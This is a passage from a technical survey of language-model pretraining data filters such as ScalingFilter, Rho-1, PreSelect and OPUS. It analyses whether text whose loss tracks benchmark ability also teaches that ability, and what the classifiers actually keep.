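A later scaling law includes data quality in the data term, not the model-size term. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, deliberately corrupted training text to different degrees and modelled the loss as A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E, where Q is data quality. For two models trained on the same data, the data term cancels, so the gap between their losses would not depend on quality. They also cite work on machine translation in which moderate noise shifted the scaling curves without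 changing the exponent. Random corruption differs from poor web writing, so this evidence weakens the theoretical argument for ScalingFilter but does not refute it.

The method could still work in practice. Li and colleagues measured the loss of GPT-2 models of several sizes on 10,000 documents each from Wikipedia, books, OpenWebText and unfiltered Common Crawl. As model size increased, loss fell faster on the first three than on Common Crawl. However, OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's training data, which could explain part of the pattern.

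For the main test, they trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens each, and every filter kept 70 per cent of the documents, far more than the tenth that DCLM keeps. These 2024 results are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 48.18 |
| Middle 70 per cent by one model's perplexity | 50.15 |
| Classifier filter with OpenWebText as the positive examples | 50.65 |
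| ScalingFilter | 51.27 |

ScalingFilter leads the classifier filter by 0.62 points. The lead was 0.40 with the batch size doubled and 1.11 with the learning rate doubled, so it was small each time. The choice of model pair matters about as much. The average was 50.31 with models of 124 and 335 million parameters and 49.99 with models of 335 and 774 million, both below the classifier filter.

### Three documents, two scores

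Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at school science. The table gives invented losses, in bits per token, for three documents. The CoLoR-Filter score is the fine-tuned copy's loss minus the prior model's (lower is better), and the ScalingFilter score is the perplexity ratio (higher is better).

| Document | Prior model | Fine-tuned copy | CoLoR-Filter score | Small model | Large model | ScalingFilter score |
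|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation of how sponges feed | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.52 |
| Page of random strings | 12.0 | 12.5 | +0.5 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 1.07 |
| Software licence copied across the web | 1.5 | 1.7 | +0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.25 |

Both methods put the random strings last, whereas a perplexity filter that kept only hard text would have put them first. CoLoR-Filter ranks the licence below the explanation because fine-tuning on science questions did not make legal text more predictable, but ScalingFilter ranks the licence first because, in this example, the large model has memorised it and the small one has learned only part of it. Memorisation can be mistaken for skill here, as it can with PreSelect's Llama panel.

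Removing duplicates from the pool would not solve the problem, because the memorisation happened when the two models were trained, and the one remaining copy would still score 3.25. The error is most likely for moderately common text. If the licence were so common that the small model had memorised it too, both losses would be close to zero and the ratio close to 1.

CoLoR-Filter can also score a clear text as poor because it is on a different subject from the fine-tuning data. If the developer had fine-tuned the copy on novels, its loss on the explanation might have risen from 3.2 to 3.7, giving a score of +0.2, while the ScalingFilter score would be unchanged.

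### Excess loss on single tokens

A good page can contain useless tokens, such as a random reference number in the middle of a proof. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) therefore score individual tokens. They first tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens while a small model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss fell clearly on only 26 per cent of the tokens, was low throughout on 51 per cent, stayed high on 11 per cent and rose on 12 per cent.

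One method first trains a reference model on chosen high-quality text. During the main training run, it computes each token's excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model. The model learns only from the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch, and the others serve only as context. A token with a loss of 5 bits under the model in training and 2 bits under the reference model has an excess loss of 3 bits and is probably worth learning. A token that both models find easy, or both find impossible, has an excess loss near 0. Because the model in training keeps changing, a token can drop out of the selection once the model has learned it. The selection therefore has to be repeated throughout training, whereas a document filter can be run once and its result saved.

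Lin and colleagues used the method to continue training existing models. In their 2024 results on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, a 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1 on nine mathematics benchmarks after learning from 60 per cent of the tokens, against 21.6 after learning from all of them. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2 after learning from 70 per cent of the tokens, against 55.8 after learning from all of them. On 80 billion tokens of general text and code, the average gain across 15 benchmarks was 6.8 per cent.

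Much of the gain in mathematics probably comes from the reference model's training text, half a billion tokens of mathematics that included questions and answers generated by GPT models. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the ordinary web pages instead, and scored tokens by that model's loss and uncertainty, the average on six of the benchmarks rose by only 3.3 points, compared with 22.6 for the main method. The two experiments also used different scoring formulas, so the reference text may not explain the whole difference.

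Later papers accept that the method works but question its cost and reach. *ssToken* (2025) credits reference-model methods with substantial gains over training on all tokens and calls for more practical ones. *ESLM* (2025) objects that reference models are expensive to train and may not generalise well. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compares Rho-1's selection with simpler choices in instruction tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. These are its results for Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, with mathematics as the target:

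| Training | MATH | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (the pretrained model) | 0.62 | 45.52 |
| All tokens | 16.66 | 40.76 |
| Tokens chosen by Rho-1's method | 14.67 | 44.91 |
| Random tokens | 11.27 | 45.29 |

The model learned more mathematics with Rho-1's method than with random selection, but less than when it trained on everything. Both selection methods preserved most of the model's general ability. The large gains seen in continued pretraining in 2024 did not carry over to this setting.

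### Named targets and hidden ones

Three of the four methods name their target openly, as a body of text that the developer supplies:

| Method | Models compared | Where the target lies |
|---|---|---|
| Moore–Lewis | An in-domain model and a general model | The in-domain text |
| CoLoR-Filter | A prior model and its fine-tuned copy | The data used for fine-tuning |
| Rho-1 | The model in training and a reference model | The reference model's training text |
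| ScalingFilter | A small model and a large model | Not stated; it depends on the pair's training data and sizes |

Li and colleagues present ScalingFilter as free of the bias that comes from a reference dataset. But the GPT-2 models it compares were trained on WebText, which OpenAI built from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so human preferences had already influenced them. To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with model pairs they trained on other data. A pair trained on Wikipedia gave an average of 51.12, close to the GPT-2 pair's 51.27. A pair trained on unfiltered Common Crawl gave 50.30, which is 2.1 points above random selection but below the classifier filter's 50.65.

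The drop suggests that the method implicitly favors text like the pair's training data, though the evidence is inconclusive. A pair trained on OpenWebText, the imitation of GPT-2's data, scored only 50.49, so chance or differences in how the pairs were trained could account for gaps of this size. Other differences between the two models, including traits unrelated to skill, can also affect which documents score well. A developer can look for such effects by scoring the same documents with a pair trained on different text and reading those whose rank changes most.

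## Whether text that predicts ability also teaches it

A score from PreSelect or the perplexity-correlation method describes how existing models behave on a text. To use it as a filter, a developer also needs an argument about what a new model would learn from that text. The argument has two premises:

1. The tracking premise: across existing models, lower loss on certain text goes with higher ability.
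2. The teaching premise: if training lowers a new model's loss on that text, the new model's ability rises.

If some text tracks models' ability, and training on that text also teaches the ability, developers should train on the text that tracks ability best. Shum and colleagues summarize this argument in their subtitle, "The Data That Predicts Is the Data That Teaches", but they present the claim that such text teaches as a hypothesis. The claim that it tracks ability has much better support.

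### The evidence that loss tracks ability

Huang and colleagues tested 31 public models on three collections of text: recent web pages from Common Crawl, code from GitHub (mostly Python) and mathematics papers. Each collection had about 100 million characters or more. They compared each model's loss on each collection with its average score on benchmarks of the matching ability. The correlation was about −0.95 in all three areas, where −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfect straight line as loss falls.

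Loss on a text predicts benchmark scores better when the text matches the ability being tested. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics benchmarks and loss on web pages, and between knowledge benchmarks and loss on code. Loss on textbooks tracked MMLU better than loss on web pages did (correlations of −0.93 and −0.89). For school mathematics problems that models solve by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone. So loss on a text carries some information about particular abilities as well as about how good a model is in general.

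Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher on GSM8K and MATH than their losses predicted. Huang and colleagues left these models out of the calculation because they found signs that the models had trained on practice questions from both benchmarks, and even on test questions from MATH. DeepSeek's coding models also scored higher than expected on HumanEval and MBPP, perhaps because of task-specific training data, although the researchers could not confirm this. These cases suggest that training can raise a benchmark score without a matching fall in loss on ordinary text.

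Results from newer code models weaken the original finding. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested recent code models on the same three Python benchmarks and found no clear correlation. This was partly because of how the models formatted their answers. On one benchmark, the scoring program could extract no code from 136 of the responses by StarCoder2, a 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers then briefly trained every model on up to 4,995 examples, chosen to teach the answer format without adding new knowledge, and the number fell to 1. They also added benchmarks on repairing, explaining and reasoning about code, and used several programming languages.

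With these changes, loss had a −0.956 correlation with the logarithm of the score. When that relationship is linear, equal falls in loss multiply the score by equal factors. If a fall of 0.05 bits per character raises a model's score from 20 to 30, the next such fall raises it to 45. The shape of this relationship makes little difference to PreSelect or gamma because both use only the order of the models. Badly formatted answers matter more because they can cause a better model to rank below a worse one and so change every document's score.

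### A proof that joins loss to training data

Thrush and colleagues give a mathematical argument for training on text that tracks ability. They assume that a model's benchmark error depends on its losses through a single weighted sum, and call this a single-index model:

y = f(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_D x_D + ε)

Here y is the model's error on the benchmark, x₁ to x_D are its losses on D web domains, and θ₁ to θ_D are unknown weights. The noise ε is independent of the losses. The function f can be any strictly increasing function, so a larger sum means a larger error.

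Their Proposition 1 concerns the case in which no weight is negative. Take any set of possible models, and draw text from the domains in proportion to the weights. The model with the lowest average loss on that text also has the lowest expected benchmark error according to the formula. The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1. They can now serve as the shares of a training mixture.
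2. The weighted sum of losses is now the average loss on that mixture. Dividing by the total only changes the scale, which f can absorb.
3. Since f always increases and the noise does not depend on the losses, a lower average loss means a lower expected error.

Suppose two domains have weights of 3 and 1, so the mixture is 75 per cent from the first and 25 per cent from the second. Model P has losses of 0.60 on the first domain and 0.80 on the second, which average 0.65 on the mixture. Model Q has losses of 0.70 and 0.40, which average 0.625. The formula therefore predicts a lower error for Q, although P is better on the domain with the larger weight. A developer who trains on this mixture minimises the same quantity that predicts the benchmark error.

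The proposition lets Thrush and colleagues choose a mixture indirectly, without knowing how each mixture changes a model's losses. They point out that they can't learn this by observing the 90 public models, because they don't know what any of those models trained on.

The argument depends on three conditions:

- No weight is negative.
- The formula holds for the new model as well as for the existing ones.
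- A fall in loss that comes from training has the same effect as a difference in loss between two existing models.

The condition on weights fails for some text. In DCLM's raw pool, the lowest gamma was −0.07, and a training mixture can't include a negative amount of text. Thrush and colleagues therefore limit each domain's share to between zero and the amount of text available. Their method then takes all the text from the highest-ranked domains, so each selected domain contributes in proportion to its size, not its weight. In the example, the second domain could supply most of the text if it were larger. The proposition therefore covers a different mixture from the one the filter produces.

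The formula also has to extrapolate far to cover the new models. Thrush and colleagues first tested their selection on models of 160 million parameters, and only 8 of the 90 models in their panel were smaller than that. The formula's predictions were weakest for models trained on unusual data, such as the Phi series. A model trained on strictly selected text has also trained on unusual data, so the formula may predict its ability poorly too.

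The last condition is another form of the teaching premise. The weights could reflect which losses and errors occur together without predicting what would happen if training changed a loss.

Estimating the weights takes one more assumption. Thrush and colleagues prove that gamma ranks the domains in the same order as the true weights, on average, if losses on different domains are independent across models and follow a bell curve. But real losses tend to rise and fall together, so a model's loss on Wikipedia helps predict its loss on news sites. In the researchers' own table of losses, the models differed mainly in their average loss.

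### When model size drives everything

Text whose loss correlates with benchmark scores across models may not teach the tested ability if something else, most obviously model size, both lowers loss on all text and raises scores. The table gives invented results for four models that differ only in size, with a mathematics benchmark as the target.

| Parameters | Benchmark score | Loss on algebra lessons | Loss on hotel reviews |
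|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 billion | 30 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 4 billion | 40 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 8 billion | 50 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Losses on both kinds of text rank the models in exactly the benchmark order. Each kind has a PreSelect score of 1, the highest possible gamma, and a Pearson correlation of −1. Suppose algebra lessons teach mathematics and hotel reviews do not. A developer trains a new 1-billion-parameter model on extra hotel reviews, and its loss on reviews falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The model in the table with a loss of 0.82 scores 40, but the new model still scores about 20.

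The table would look the same if the reviews taught mathematics and the lessons did not. We can't use the single-index formula to find out which of them teaches it either, because any non-negative weights, with at least one above zero, give a sum that falls as the models grow and so fit the four models equally well.

One possible remedy is to subtract each model's average loss before comparing models. Wu and colleagues do something similar when they compare benchmarks. Because weak models have high perplexity on nearly everything, they express each model's values relative to its own average. In the table, the subtraction leaves −0.05, −0.055, −0.06 and −0.065 for algebra and the same numbers with a plus sign for reviews, so algebra scores 1 and reviews score 0.

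That is the right answer, but only because the invented loss on algebra falls faster with model size than the loss on reviews. If the loss on reviews fell faster, the correction would select the reviews. It selects the text whose loss falls fastest as models grow, which need not be the text that teaches the skill.

PreSelect's panel is close to this example. Its six Llama models rank by size, so the benchmarks are needed to order only two of the 15 pairs, those in which both models are the same size. If a developer ranked the models by size and broke ties at random, the resulting scores would differ from PreSelect's by at most 2/15. With this panel, "predictive strength" mostly measures how reliably the loss on a document falls as Llama models get larger.

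Thrush and colleagues' results on DCLM's cleaned pool also fit the example. Nearly every domain there had a gamma close to the ceiling, and selection brought no benefit. In the raw pool, gamma varied much more and the gains were large. The researchers note that they could have taken the narrow range in the cleaned pool as a warning before they trained anything.

Another explanation is that the text in the cleaned pool was all about equally good, leaving nothing to select. The experiments by Shum and colleagues count against this. Their filter beat random selection on a pool cleaned with similar rules and duplicate removal, so some text in that pool did produce better models.

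Size is not the only influence on the correlations, since mathematics papers track mathematics benchmarks better than web pages do. Selection with the 90-model panel also favoured French text when the target was in French. Thrush and colleagues trained a separate model on the text selected for each benchmark, and each model was typically the best of them on its own benchmark. They report gains well beyond those from filtering by language.

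Differences in training data can explain these results. If a company adds more French text to its training mixture, the added text both lowers its model's loss on French and raises its French scores. A correlation between loss and scores that arises this way is some evidence that the text teaches the ability. A panel of models with varied training data should therefore be more informative than a panel from one family, whose members differ mainly in size.

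Mixed model families failed in early trials by Shum and colleagues, which seems to count against this, but they attribute the failure to prompt noise. The formatting failures that Xuyang and colleagues found make that explanation more plausible. The Llama panel's success may also have little to do with its benchmarks. Text whose loss falls steadily as models get larger may simply contain more patterns worth learning, which is the idea behind ScalingFilter.

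### Measuring the effect of training text directly

Some methods avoid the problem of model size by measuring how training on a text changes one model, or several of the same size.

DsDm, which Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry introduced in 2024, uses datamodels. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's benchmark score from its training data. In the standard approach, researchers train many models on different data mixtures, test each one on the benchmark, and fit the formula to the results. For example, if otherwise similar models average 34 with a certain group of websites in the mixture and 31 without it, the formula attributes about 3 points to that group. Since the researchers choose the mixtures and can hold model size fixed, size cannot explain the difference.

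Thrush and colleagues put the cost of the training runs at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for a hard benchmark such as MMLU, because even models with a billion parameters often score no better than chance on it. Researchers can use smaller models and easier tests, but they must then assume that the effects carry over to larger models. Websites also usually far outnumber training runs, so the formula needs assumptions about how the effects of different sites combine.

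MATES, a 2024 method by Yu and colleagues, estimates the influence of documents during pretraining, meaning how much training on each one changes the model's results on held-out data. A small influence model learns to predict this and adapts as the main model's data needs change. The method assumes that these predictions are accurate across the data pool. A follow-up, Group-MATES, emphasises that the value of a group of documents is not simply the sum of their separate values. For example, two near-copies of a useful page are worth less than twice as much as one.

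Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, choose data at every step of training. Each step begins with a group of candidate texts, 32 in their experiments with GPT-2 models. OPUS estimates how much each candidate would reduce the loss on a proxy set if the model took one training step on it. To build the proxy set, the method searches the pretraining data for the documents most similar to benchmark questions. The score of a candidate z is

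U(z) = η · (u_z · g) − η² · (u_z · G),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The vector u_z describes how the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the model, would change the model's parameters after seeing z. The vector g does the same job for the proxy set, except that it leaves out the optimiser's adjustments. G is the sum of the u vectors of the candidates already chosen. The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The first term is large when training on z would push the model in the direction that helps on the proxy set, and the second lowers the score of a candidate that repeats what others have already contributed.

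Suppose a model has only two parameters, η is 0.5 and g is (2, 1).

| Candidate | u | Score at first | Score after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3.0 | Already chosen |
| B, nearly a copy of A | (2.8, 0) | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| C | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

B starts well ahead of C but falls behind once A is in the batch. OPUS then draws candidates at random, giving those with higher scores a greater chance, so that errors in the estimates do not always favour the same kind of text.

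OPUS adds only 4.7 per cent more computation, because it reuses quantities that training already produces and compresses them into short vectors. It also scores just 512 tokens of each candidate, although the training sequences in the GPT-2 experiments had 6,144 or 24,576 tokens. But OPUS has to repeat its scoring in every training run, unlike a filter that a developer runs once.

The formula simplifies by assuming that loss changes linearly over one step, that the optimiser's internal state stays fixed while candidates are compared, and that the loss has the same curvature in every direction. It also considers only the next training step, so it may undervalue text that helps only later in training.

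OPUS measures how training text affects loss, which Thrush and colleagues could not observe. Its proxy set consists of documents that resemble benchmark questions, so it still assumes, without measuring, that lower loss on those documents means better answers. The assumption seems reasonable for text so close to the target, and a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model trained with OPUS averaged 2.2 points more across ten benchmarks than one trained on randomly selected text.

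### Whether the premise has to be true

Developers can reply that if the selected text reliably gives better models, correlation is a useful rule of thumb whatever the reason. Some evidence supports this view. PreSelect beat random selection at three model sizes, and on the C4 dataset it scored a little higher on average than DsDm and MATES, which try to measure the effect of training data directly.

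The results of Thrush and colleagues support the same conclusion. Domains chosen by gamma predicted benchmark results only slightly better than plain average loss did, yet models trained on the selected text clearly beat models trained on random text. Thrush and colleagues conclude that such a small advantage can still lead to effective selection.

This defence justifies a filter only in settings like those where someone has tested it. A developer who wants a coding model cannot assume that switching to coding benchmarks will make the scores pick out text that teaches coding. With PreSelect's Llama panel, the switch could change the scores by at most 2/15, unless the new benchmarks rank a smaller model above a larger one. If text that predicts an ability doesn't also teach it, each new target or data pool needs its own training trial, which removes much of the saving that made these methods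 attractive.

A controlled experiment could test the teaching premise directly:

1. Divide a data pool into 20 groups of documents with very different correlation scores but similar lengths and similar scores from an ordinary quality classifier.
2. Train identical small models on a shared base mixture, each with the same amount of text added from one group, and repeat every run with three random seeds.
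3. Compare the benchmark gain from each group with its correlation score.

The experiment would need only a modest amount of compute. Thrush and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens in under three hours on four A100 GPUs, so 60 such runs would take less than 720 GPU-hours. Models this small can handle only easy benchmarks, and a positive result would need to be repeated at a larger scale.

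If the gains rose with the correlation scores, the premise that text that predicts ability also teaches it would hold, at least for these models and benchmarks. If the gains were unrelated to the scores, the filters probably succeed because they select for the same traits as ordinary quality classifiers. Researchers could also score the groups with two panels, one of models that differ in size and one of equal-sized models that differ in training data. If size is the main problem, the equal-sized panel should predict the gains better. That panel would need consistent answer formats, or the prompt noise that Shum and colleagues blame for their failed trials could hide the difference.

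## Turning the scores into a filter and inspecting what it keeps

PreSelect scores only a sample of the data pool, so its fastText classifier selects the final documents. These can differ from those selected using the original score, so a developer needs to know how the classifier works and which documents it keeps.

### PreSelect's pipeline

Shum and colleagues build the filter in four steps:

1. Calculate the predictive strength of the 900,000 sampled documents, 300 from each of the 3,000 most frequent web domains.
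2. Label about 200,000 documents with a score of exactly 1 as positive examples. Label about 200,000 others as negative examples, starting with those that score 0 and working upwards.
3. Train a fastText classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Run the classifier over the pool and keep the top-scoring 10 per cent.

For a model with a billion parameters, the filter keeps 30 billion of the pool's 300 billion tokens. The last step needs no GPUs, and Shum and colleagues ran it on a machine with four 96-core processors.

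The sample gives a small website as much weight as a huge one. Websites outside the 3,000 contribute no examples, so the classifier has to judge their pages by words it learned from other websites. The labelling step also leaves out about 500,000 documents with middling scores. A document that scores 14/15 is not a positive example, even though only one pair of models is out of order.

fastText adds an invisible end marker to every training document and treats it as a word. If the classifier learned that the marker was a bad sign, short documents would score worse than long ones, because the marker makes up a larger share of a short text. Shum and colleagues avoided this by setting the marker's weight to zero.

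The example code for the released classifier on Hugging Face keeps every document scored at a probability of 0.5 or higher, whereas the experiments kept the top 10 per cent. The share of text that a fixed cut-off keeps varies from pool to pool, so developers who copy the code should check how much of their text it keeps.

### What a score loses when words replace models

fastText learns 100 numbers for each word and word pair, averages them over the document and turns the average into a probability that the document belongs with the positive examples. PreSelect's score depends on how well models predict each token from the text before it, but the classifier ignores almost all of that order. If someone shuffled the sentences of a proof, the models' losses would rise and the classifier's output would hardly change.

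The classifier can therefore reproduce the score only where a page's vocabulary reflects its predictive strength. It gives similar outputs for two pages with similar words, even if one is well argued and the other incoherent. Because it was trained on pages from the two extremes of predictive strength, its output is also not an estimate of that strength.

The simplification may also help, because a classifier trained on 400,000 examples mostly picks up patterns that recur in many of them, which averages out some of the noise in single-document scores. Thrush and colleagues found that models did slightly better when trained on pages chosen by a fastText classifier than when trained on the selected websites whole. They suggest this is because the classifier works on individual pages.

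How much accuracy a fastText copy loses probably depends on the score it copies. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* uses a fastText version of FineWeb-Edu's larger classifier and describes its accuracy as comparable. Educational value may be easy to recognise from vocabulary, though this need not be true of predictive strength. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also replaces a compute-heavy score with fastText, and notes that fine-tuned language models are an alternative with a different balance of speed and accuracy. It trains its classifier to separate the top 10 per cent of documents from the remaining 90 per cent, so it leaves out no documents in between.

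Shum and colleagues do not report how often their classifier agrees with the score it replaces. A developer can measure this by holding back some of the 900,000 scored documents, running the classifier on them and comparing the two rankings.

### Why classifier filters favour text unlike the pool

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is only partly true that a classifier trained on good examples selects text that resembles them. The study, from Apple, first appeared in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*.

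Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of documents from a "good" set and from the pool. A perfect classifier would give document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_pool(x)) = r / (r + 1), where r = p_good(x) / p_pool(x).

Here p_good(x) and p_pool(x) are the probabilities of x in the good set and in the pool. The score rises with the likelihood ratio r, so a document ranks high if it is common in the good set and rare in the pool. Moore and Lewis estimated the same kind of ratio with two language models.

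An invented example shows the consequence.

| Kind of page | Share of good set | Share of pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with answers | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Explanatory articles | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| News reports | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Spam and menus | 0% | 49.5% | 0 |

A filter that keeps 50.5 per cent of this pool removes the spam. The remaining text is about 1 per cent questions, 59 per cent articles and 40 per cent news, which is fairly close to the good set. If the filter keeps only 10 per cent, it keeps all the questions but no news, so the selection is 5 per cent questions and 95 per cent articles. At 0.5 per cent, only questions remain. As the filter gets stricter, the selection first moves closer to the good set and then further away.

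Nait Saada and colleagues saw this pattern in models of 350 million parameters, each trained on 8 billion tokens. They trained a classifier on each good set and varied the share of the RedPajama V2 pool it kept. The good sets included OpenOrca (a collection of instructions and answers), KnowledgePile (web text on specialist subjects), a collection of mathematical web pages, DCLM's mix of positive examples, and the questions from the ARC Easy benchmark itself.

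Accuracy on ARC Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, although it dipped at the strictest settings when the good set was mathematics. Loss on the good set fell at first and then rose, except when the good set was ARC Easy. When the good set was OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, the models trained on the strictest selections had higher loss on it than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

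To find out why benchmark scores could rise at the same time, the researchers split KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. They conclude that the filter in effect also discards the parts of KnowledgePile that look like ordinary web text. Those parts seem to matter less for the benchmark. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth improved its ARC Easy score, while fine-tuning it on all of KnowledgePile did not.

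The researchers also used importance sampling, which draws documents from the pool so that their mixture matches the good set. With OpenOrca, this gave lower loss on the good set than the classifier filter did, but also lower benchmark scores.

In another experiment, the researchers first kept the 20 per cent of the pool most like OpenOrca, which gave them a good set large enough to train on directly. They then trained a second classifier with that text as its good set and kept the top 1 per cent. A model trained on the 1 per cent reached 53.8 per cent accuracy, against 50.1 per cent for a model trained on the large good set. They take this as evidence that filtering can beat collecting more good data. But their large good set was itself filtered web text, so the result supports a second, stricter round of filtering and doesn't show that filtered web pages beat carefully curated writing.

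They also asked whether the classifier's scores really measure "quality". They reasoned that training on truly better text should produce a model that does better even on the worse text. This mostly held when the worse text was documents with shuffled tokens, but not when they ranked documents by classifier score. Training on text with middling scores sometimes gave better results across the range of scores than training on the highest-scoring text, perhaps because the middling text was more varied.

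### How far this carries over to PreSelect

Nait Saada and colleagues studied classifiers that compare chosen good text with the pool. DCLM's filter works this way, and the classifier of Thrush and colleagues comes close, because it separates selected websites from all the rest. PreSelect draws both groups of examples from the pool and leaves out the middle. The argument about ratios still applies, but the ratio is different:

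r = p(x among documents that score 1) / p(x among the lowest-scoring documents).

PreSelect's classifier therefore favours text that is rare among the *worst-scoring* documents, whether or not it is rare in the whole pool. A kind of page that is common among both the positive and negative examples gets a middling score, even if it supplies many of the positive ones. As with KnowledgePile, the classifier in effect filters the positive examples, favouring those least like the negative ones.

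The experimental results may not carry over to PreSelect, because Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier based on numerical summaries of meaning rather than word lists, and relied mainly on one benchmark. PreSelect also has no outside set of good documents on which to measure loss. One could run a comparable test by holding back some documents with a score of 1, training models on increasingly strict selections, and checking whether loss on the held-back documents keeps falling or starts to rise.

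### Reading the words

A fastText classifier is easy to inspect, because a developer can calculate what each word contributes. Shum and colleagues define a word's influence as the gap between the positive and negative outputs for a document that contains only that word. They did this for their own filter, DCLM's, and one based on domain-level perplexity correlations. These are some of the strongest words in each:

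| Filter | Words that count for a document | Words that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| PreSelect | ^, Likes, MIT, Retrieved, Received, Azure, Tolkien, Math | Register, Details, Comments, Updated:, COVID-19, tho |
| DCLM | Why, Answer:, Additionally, assistant., Edit:, Generate | Comment, Posted, Post, Comments |
| Perplexity correlations | Archives, Navigation, Commenting, Gamercard, Sleeps | Login, macrumors, Shipping, Subscription |

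Because fastText averages over the document, a word's effect shrinks as the text gets longer. "COVID-19" has an influence of −304 in PreSelect. If we count only single words, which Shum and colleagues found makes little difference, replacing one neutral word with "COVID-19" in a 500-word page shifts the log-odds by −304/500, or about −0.61. This would lower a page's probability from 0.50 to 0.35. In a 50-word page, the same replacement would lower it from 0.50 to about 0.002. Influence measures the effect of one occurrence, so a rare word like "Tolkien" can have a high influence but affect only the few pages that contain it.

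DCLM's words match its positive examples. "Answer:", "assistant." and "Generate" come from instructions, while "Edit:" is typical of Reddit posts. Shum and colleagues read PreSelect's list as a mixture of code, education and question answering. But PreSelect's classifier may have learned the layout of certain websites along with the nature of their text. A caret opens each footnote in the plain text of many Wikipedia articles, often close to the word "Retrieved". "Likes" and "Received" may be counters from forum profiles, and "MIT" could be the university or a software licence. "Youre" and "Youll", without their apostrophes, are also among the 50 strongest positive words. A developer could check by deleting the footnotes from a sample of Wikipedia articles and scoring them again.

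The words of the perplexity-correlation filter look even more like website boilerplate, which Shum and colleagues attribute to noise from labelling whole websites. For example, "sleeps" fits holiday-rental listings, and the rental site HomeAway is among the 15 largest sources of the text this filter selects.

### Words from 2020 and 2021

PreSelect's 50 strongest negative words include "COVID-19" (−304), "coronavirus" (−227), "2020" (−224) and "2021" (−193). One possible cause is the age of the panel's training data, since pages about events too recent for Llama 1 would lose their perfect scores. The words could get negative weights without those pages scoring low enough to become negative examples, because a word that is rare among the positive examples counts against a document even if it is no more common than usual among the negative ones.

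DCLM's 50 strongest negative words include eight different years between 2009 and 2019, probably because blog posts and comments carry dates. The only years on PreSelect's list are 2020 and 2021. If date stamps alone explained them, earlier years should appear too. Their absence fits the explanation based on training data but doesn't prove it, because many pages that mention the pandemic are short notices about opening hours or deliveries, which might score badly with any panel.

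The losses that PreSelect has already computed would allow a direct test. If the age of the data is the cause, pages about the pandemic should fail mainly in the five pairs that match a smaller Llama 2 model with a larger Llama 1 model, and no more often than other pages in the seven pairs within one series. If the pages are poor, the failures should be spread more widely. This matters because the filter could leave a model with less knowledge of those years for reasons unrelated to writing quality.

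### Websites and lengths

Shum and colleagues also list the 15 largest websites in each filter's selection from the same pool. The figures below are percentages of all characters, and a dash means the site was not among the 15 largest. The last column covers domain-level perplexity correlations, which select whole websites.

| Website | Random sample | PreSelect | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Domain-level correlations |
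|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 0.36 | 3.12 | 0.44 | 0.85 | – |
| fanfiction.net | 0.12 | 0.74 | – | – | 0.83 |
| nifty.org (erotic fiction) | 0.11 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.90 |
| literotica.com (erotic fiction) | 0.06 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.58 |
| The Guardian | 0.12 | – | – | – | 1.12 |
| Stack Overflow | – | 0.38 | 0.46 | – | – |
| All 15 largest sites | 1.6 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 9.9 |

Each filter keeps about a tenth of the pool, so if it keeps all of a site, that site's share should grow about tenfold. The shares of the ten sites that the domain-level method kept and that also appear in the random list grew 6.8- to 9.7-fold. Under PreSelect, Wikipedia's share grew 8.7-fold, literotica.com's 7.5-fold and nifty.org's 6.3-fold, so PreSelect seems to keep nearly all of Wikipedia and most of the two erotic-fiction sites. DCLM keeps only about an eighth of Wikipedia, and FineWeb-Edu about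 a quarter.

The domain-level method shows the opposite danger. It must have thrown out all or nearly all of Wikipedia, because a complete Wikipedia would have topped its list. It filled its quota from only about 1,500 websites. DCLM leans towards forums such as Physics Forums, Reddit and the Stack Exchange sites, and FineWeb-Edu leans towards reference works and scientific publishers.

A third erotic site, sexstories.com, supplies 0.25 per cent of PreSelect's text, bringing the total for the three to 1.39 per cent. Shum and colleagues class literotica.com as literature and note that literature sites have a high share of positive examples. Finding out whether this material changes how a model behaves would take a separate test. The table doesn't show whether DCLM also raised the share of these sites, since a site could make up as much as about 0.2 per cent of DCLM's selection without being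 listed.

Fiction may score well because it is long. A model's average loss is less noisy on a long story than on a short page, so all six models are more likely to fall in the expected order on the story. The domain-level method, which normally uses a varied panel of models, also gives high scores to the same sites, so the Llama panel is probably not the only cause. A developer could cut every document to the same length before scoring and see whether fiction still scores higher.

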